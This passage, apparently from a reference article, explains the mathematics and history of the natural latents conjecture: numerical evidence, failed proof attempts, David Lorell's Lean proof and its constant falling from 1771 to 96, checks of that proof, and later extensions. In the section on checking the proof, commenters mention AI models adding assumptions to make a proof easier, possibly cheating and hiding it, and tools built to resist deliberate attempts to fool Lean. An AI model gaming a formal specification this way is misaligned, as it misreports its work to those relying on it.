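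One reader objected to wanting a symmetric measure, since KL divergence is supposed to be asymmetric. It measures how much is lost by modelling a true distribution with a false one. Another asked what that means for subjective probabilities, where neither distribution is the true one. In this case the asymmetry has a clear meaning. The original errors measure how well simplified forecasts predict Λ, while the resampled error measures how well they predict Λ', and a forecast can predict Λ well but Λ' very badly.

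### Evidence that the conjecture is true

Harwood and Gillen kept working on the original KL version part time and reported their results in January 2026. They had no general proof, but thought the conjecture was probably true. Their starting point was that two kinds of deterministic latent are always available. One is a constant, whose only error is I(X1;X2). The other is a copy of one observable, whose only error is H(X1|X2) for a copy of X1 and H(X2|X1) for a copy of X2. The best deterministic latent therefore has a total error of at most

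min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)].

Copying works well when the observables are nearly identical, and a constant works well when they are nearly independent, so the hard cases lie in between.

Let X1 be a fair bit, and let X2 differ from it with probability 0.11. The entropy of an event with probability 0.11 is almost exactly half a bit, so a latent that copies one of the bits and a constant latent both have a total error of about 0.50 bits. No other function of the two bits has a lower total error. The counterexample proposed in the bounty's comments also reduces to two fair bits, which differ with probability 0.10.

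A stochastic latent Λ can do much better. When the bits agree, Λ equals their shared value with probability 0.95 and the opposite value otherwise. When they differ, Λ is a fair coin flip. Λ carries 0.635 bits of information about the pair and 0.533 bits about either observable alone. Each redundancy error is the difference, about 0.103 bits. The mediation error is 0.070 bits, which is the 0.500 bits that X1 and X2 share, minus 0.533, plus 0.103.

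| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy given X1 | Redundancy given X2 | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.009 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.509 | 0.250 |
| Stochastic latent | 0.070 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.275 | 0.103 |

The redundancy errors in the first three rows are deterministic, and those in the last row are stochastic. The best deterministic total is about 1.82 times the stochastic total (0.500/0.275). This is the worst ratio Harwood and Gillen found for binary variables, including unfair ones.

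When latents are judged by their largest error, as they were in the bounty, "X1 and X2" now beats a copy, as it did in the counterexample from the bounty's comments. Its largest error is 0.25 bits, 2.4 times that of the stochastic latent. Lowering the 0.95 to 0.94 balances the stochastic latent's errors better and raises the ratio to about 2.7. So no function of these two bits keeps every error within 2ε, the tighter of the two bounds that Wentworth and Lorell had said they would accept, although 3ε is still possible here.

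For fair bits, Harwood and Gillen came close to a full proof. Their numerical optimiser kept finding stochastic latents of the form used above, with a coin flip when the bits differ. Only one number remained to be chosen, and the algebra program Mathematica gave its best value as a root of a sixth-degree polynomial. They showed that any small change to the resulting latent increases the total error, but did not rule out a better latent of a quite different form. When the bits differ more than a quarter of the time, a constant latent passes the same local test, even against stochastic latents, and the ratio drops to 1.

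Larger variables were harder to test because the optimiser often stopped at a latent that was only locally optimal. For observables with three values each, one program searched over distributions and another searched for the best latents for each distribution. The worst ratios clustered around 1.79, apart from a few higher ones that arose when the second program failed to find the best latents. The search missed the true maximum, which must be at least the 1.82 found for bits, because a three-valued variable that never takes its third value is equivalent to a bit. A reader of *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* later reported a case with a ratio of at least 1.948.

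### Attempts at a general proof

The copy and constant latents suggested trying to prove that the total error of every stochastic latent is at least some fixed fraction of min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)]. This would prove the conjecture, because a copy or a constant would always be good enough. Harwood and Gillen tried to show that if any two of the stochastic errors are small, the third must be large, but they could not derive the contradiction they needed.

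They also tried treating a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. KL divergence is convex, so the redundancy error of a mixture is at most the average error of its parts. They needed an inequality in the opposite direction, showing that mixing cannot reduce the error too much. Known "reverse Jensen" inequalities gave this bound only up to a factor that grows without limit in some cases, and even a successful version would not have covered mediation.

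A commenter then showed, and Harwood accepted, that the strategy cannot work in general. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is an exact deterministic natural latent, so the stochastic error is zero. But I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1) are all k bits, so no positive fraction of their minimum can be a lower bound on that error. The conjecture holds in this example, but proving it requires finding the shared half, which is neither a constant nor a copy of either string.

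Another proposal on LessWrong was to look for a deterministic function of the observables that carries exactly as much information as Λ about X1, about X2 and about the pair. It would have the same three errors as Λ, since these depend only on those amounts and on the distribution of the observables. But such a function need not exist, since in the two-bit example the best deterministic total error is 1.82 times the stochastic one. The proposal would therefore have to allow some loss of information, and a proof would have to bound that loss, which was the original difficulty. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a later post, reports that its methods settle the question only for Gaussian variables.

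Harwood and Gillen ended their January report without a promising lead on the general case. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve it within a year or two.

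## The machine-checked proof and the size of the constant (since August 2026)

Harwood and Gillen had thought an automated proof possible within a year or two, and it arrived after seven months. On August 11, 2026, David Lorell announced on LessWrong that the conjecture is true, with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lorell had spent about a month testing ways to have language models translate mathematics into Lean and search for proofs there, rather than repairing the 2025 argument. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* now links to the result at the top, above the failed proof.

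### What Lorell proved

The theorem compares total errors. There is a single number C such that, for any X1 and X2 with finitely many values, some function Γ of the pair (X1,X2) satisfies

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C·[I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)]

for every latent Λ. The left side is the total deterministic error of Γ, and the bracket on the right is the total stochastic error of Λ.

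Because C comes first in that sentence, the same number has to work for every distribution, whether the observables are two coin flips or two files of a million bits each. If C could vary with the distribution, the exact case would already prove the claim. If the best stochastic total is zero, the block label has no error, and if it is positive, some multiple of it exceeds the error of a constant latent. The order of Γ and Λ doesn't matter, because finite observables have only finitely many functions, apart from relabelling, so one of them has the lowest total and works against every Λ.

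Lorell considers this form stronger than the original goal. It also drops the failed proof's assumption that every pair of values can occur. C was 1771, and Lorell did not try to explain where the number comes from. He also did not write the proof out in prose, because it was "not suitable for even impolite human company".

### Checking the proof

Readers don't have to follow such an argument to know that it is valid. Lean's kernel, the program at the core of the system, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, whether a person or a model wrote it. But Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (2026) that a machine-checked proof shows only that its conclusion follows from its assumptions. The formal statement may still not mean what readers think it means.

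Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of a misstated theorem. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This claim is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is fairly harmless, since a false statement has no proof. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse, because the proof will then be accepted. Letting C depend on the distribution would have been a mistake of that kind.

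The amount a person has to read varies widely. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups has around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, by Xena's count. Lorell's statement needs little more than finite probability distributions, entropy and mutual information. A reader who went through the statement and the definitions behind it thought the statement was correct.

Another reader had a team of AI models look for exploits and for mismatches with the intended theorem, and they reported none. Someone replied that models reading AI-written text might adopt the frame of mind of the model that wrote it, including an intent to cheat and hide it. A commenter provided a better check, having written a formal statement of the conjecture without AI before Lorell's post appeared. With some connecting code, Lorell's files prove that statement too. The commenter also ran the proof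 through comparator, a checking tool built to withstand deliberate attempts to fool Lean, and so no longer had to trust anything an AI had written. This was a reasonable precaution, as the commenter had seen models add assumptions to make their job easier.

The remaining possible source of error is the kernel itself. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes a recent kernel bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The bug let through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, that appeared on July 25. De Moura and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after the bug was reported to them on July 28. The false proof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker, but only through a second, unrelated bug. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default. There is no sign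 that Lorell's proof exploits a bug like these. A commenter's AI model later rebuilt an improved version of the code from scratch and found no placeholders for missing steps and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

### From 1771 to 96

One commenter soon used Anthropic's model Fable to lower the constant to 698, though at first this was a separate result in the code and the main theorems still had 1771. A later revision lowered it to 96, and the person who posted it thought single digits were not far off. As of early December 2026, 96 seems to be the lowest proved value.

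A lower bound on C is easier to prove, because a single pair of observables is enough. The bound is the lowest total error among all functions of the pair, divided by the total error of a good stochastic latent. For two bits there are only 15 functions to compare. In Lorell's tests the highest ratio was repeatedly near 1.838, close to the 1.82 that Harwood and Gillen had found. A commenter suspected that the true figure was higher, and a case with a ratio of at least 1.948 was later found. The best possible C therefore lies between 1.948 and 96. Lorell expects it to be between 2 and 5.

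If no stochastic error exceeds ε, a constant of C = 96 keeps each deterministic error within 288ε, down from 5,313ε in the first version. Wentworth and Lorell had asked for 2ε or 3ε. Lowering C alone cannot close this gap, since even C = 1.948 would give about 5.8ε. Reaching 3ε would require a proof that treats the three errors separately.

A factor of 96 is very loose in practice. In the earlier example of a coin of unknown bias, with 1,000 flips per batch, the bias has a total stochastic error of about one bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 96 bits. But a constant latent has a total error of only 3.9 bits, which is all the information the two batches share, and the first four binary digits of the bias have a total error of about 1.5 bits. Doubling the batch size adds half a bit of shared information, so the guarantee would improve on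 a constant latent only with more than 10⁵⁸ flips per batch.

The theorem does meet the bounty's other conditions. The bound holds for errors of any size and goes to zero as the stochastic errors do. So if the stochastic errors shrink along a series of systems, as they might when measurements improve, there are deterministic latents whose errors shrink at least in proportion.

The proof does not give a practical way to find those latents. A computer could in principle try every function of X1 and X2, but there are about ten billion of them even when each observable has only four values. Lorell wanted a simpler proof next, ideally a constructive one that would show how to build Γ. Neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

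### More than two observables

Wentworth and Lorell define natural latents for any number of observables, while Lorell's theorem covers two. A commenter working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has since produced a Lean proof for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number.

With three or more observables, redundancy can be weak or strong. Weak redundancy means the latent can still be recovered after losing any one observable, while strong redundancy means it can be recovered from any single observable. For example, a secret split among three people so that any two can reconstruct it, but nobody can alone, is only weakly redundant. The two forms are easy to confuse because they coincide for two observables. The commenter had meant to prove the result for strong redundancy, but noticed only after posting that the first version of the proof covered weak redundancy. An update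 added the strong form and all the intermediate forms. The September 2025 paper uses the strong form, so its claim to lose no generality needed the updated proof.

### A stronger version that fails

The same commenter disliked the use of totals and wanted a stronger result, in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and its redundancy errors are at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's. Lorell's theorem doesn't guarantee this because it limits only the total, so a smaller error of one kind can offset a larger error of another. For example, the coin's bias mediates perfectly, but the first four digits of the bias leave half a bit of dependence between the batches. Another reader then posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model.

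In the earlier example of two fair bits that differ with probability 0.11, I(X1;X2) and H(X1|X2) are both 0.50 bits. The stochastic latent equals X1 with probability t and is blank otherwise, as decided by a separate coin. Its mediation error is (1−t)·0.50 bits. One redundancy error is t·0.50 bits and the other is zero.

A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.50 bits, which is slightly too much however small t is. For any other function Γ, the four possible pairs can be drawn as the corners of a square, where each side joins two pairs with the same X1 or the same X2. If Γ differs between the two ends of a side, knowing only the shared value leaves Γ uncertain, which adds 0.25 bits to the redundancy errors. A non-constant Γ must change along at least two sides, because going around the square returns it to its starting value. Its redundancy errors therefore total at least 0.50 bits,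 which is 1/t times the stochastic figure. This ratio is 100 when t is 0.01, and it grows without limit as t shrinks.

The coin gives the stochastic latent its advantage. It switches between two latents, a copy of X1 and a constant, and since the result shows which is in use, each error is a weighted average of theirs. Adjusting t moves the errors smoothly from those of the constant to those of the copy. A function of X1 and X2 has no outside coin, so once the limit on mediation falls even slightly below the constant's error, every deterministic latent that meets it has at least as much error as a copy.

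The failure is narrow, though. With t at 0.01, the constant qualifies again if another 0.005 bits of mediation error are allowed, and it has no redundancy error. If the deterministic latent may have up to twice the mediation error of the stochastic one, the ratio in this family of examples never exceeds 2. The counterexample doesn't contradict Lorell's theorem either, because the constant and the stochastic latent have the same total error here, 0.50 bits. The commenter accepted the counterexample and is looking at a weaker version.

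### What the theorem gives the agenda

The theorem largely answers the worry that had kept Wentworth and Lorell using stochastic latents in their first draft, namely that a theory of deterministic latents alone would be too narrow. Suppose Alice has a stochastic natural latent Λ with total error s, and let Γ be the function that the theorem provides. The chain rule then gives

H(Γ|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2)

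I(Λ;X1,X2|Γ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Γ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)

The right-hand sides contain all three errors of Λ and all three of Γ, so they total at most s + 96s = 97s. If s is small enough, Λ nearly determines Γ, and the rest of Λ carries almost no information about the observables. In the exact case, a stochastic natural latent is the block label plus irrelevant noise. The theorem extends this to the approximate case, with Γ in place of the label. Bob's latent also determines Γ, to within its own mediation error plus 96s, so Alice and Bob can translate through Γ without assuming independent latents, as the draft had to.

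In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, the 2024 post on the theory, one variable "determines" another if little entropy remains in the second once the first is known. The post left open whether this also means that one can usually guess the second variable from the first. It does, because the best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the remaining entropy in bits. If X1 leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about Γ, the best guess based on X1 is right at least 95% of the time. But to guarantee that accuracy with a constant of 96, the stochastic errors would have to total no more than about 0.001 bits, which is a strict requirement for real data.

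Readers have so far learned little from the proof about why the theorem is true. One asked whether the problem had been so hard because some intermediate theory was missing or because the conjecture itself was unnatural. Lorell had no idea. He had not gone over the internals of the proof very carefully, which he called both a drawback and a selling point of working in Lean. At least one hint comes from the version that reached 698, which uses maximal correlation, according to Claude Opus 5's notes on the code. Maximal correlation is the highest correlation between any function of X1 and any function of X2. It is zero if the observables are independent and reaches 1 only if the possible pairs fall into separate blocks. It could therefore detect blocks joined by a few rare errors, which the proof of the exact case cannot do.

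A proof with a smaller constant might be more informative. If the true value is about 2, as one participant in the discussion argued, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on mechanisms that have little to do with the structure of the problem. Another participant spent about two weeks trying to get a proof from Fable, then another week on a Lean version that always needed "only a couple more sessions". They gave up after dozens of rounds of flaws and fixes, but promised to take as long as necessary to understand a proof with a small constant.

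Opinions also differ on how much the theorem matters. Wentworth and Lorell expected in 2025 to build nearly all their later work on it. The commenter who extended it to more observables enjoyed the challenge but doubted that the problem was particularly important to the natural abstractions agenda compared with much else. That doubt has some merit, because the theorem assumes a stochastic natural latent with small errors, and a better constant would not show that real environments contain such a latent or help anyone find one inside a neural network.

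### The prize money

After the August 2025 proof failed, Wentworth and Lorell added "Nope, nevermind" to the note that had closed the bounty, but did not make clear whether the offer was open again. The announcement of the failed proof still describes the bounty as officially closed.

Lorell, one of the two people offering the money, produced the proof that worked. He thanked Harwood and Gillen for finding the flaw in the earlier proof but did not mention the prize. Even if the offer was open, whether a proof with a factor of 288 qualified would have been a judgement call under its terms. No public record has turned up of a full or partial payment to Lorell, to Harwood and Gillen, or to the people who lowered the constant, though someone may have been paid privately.
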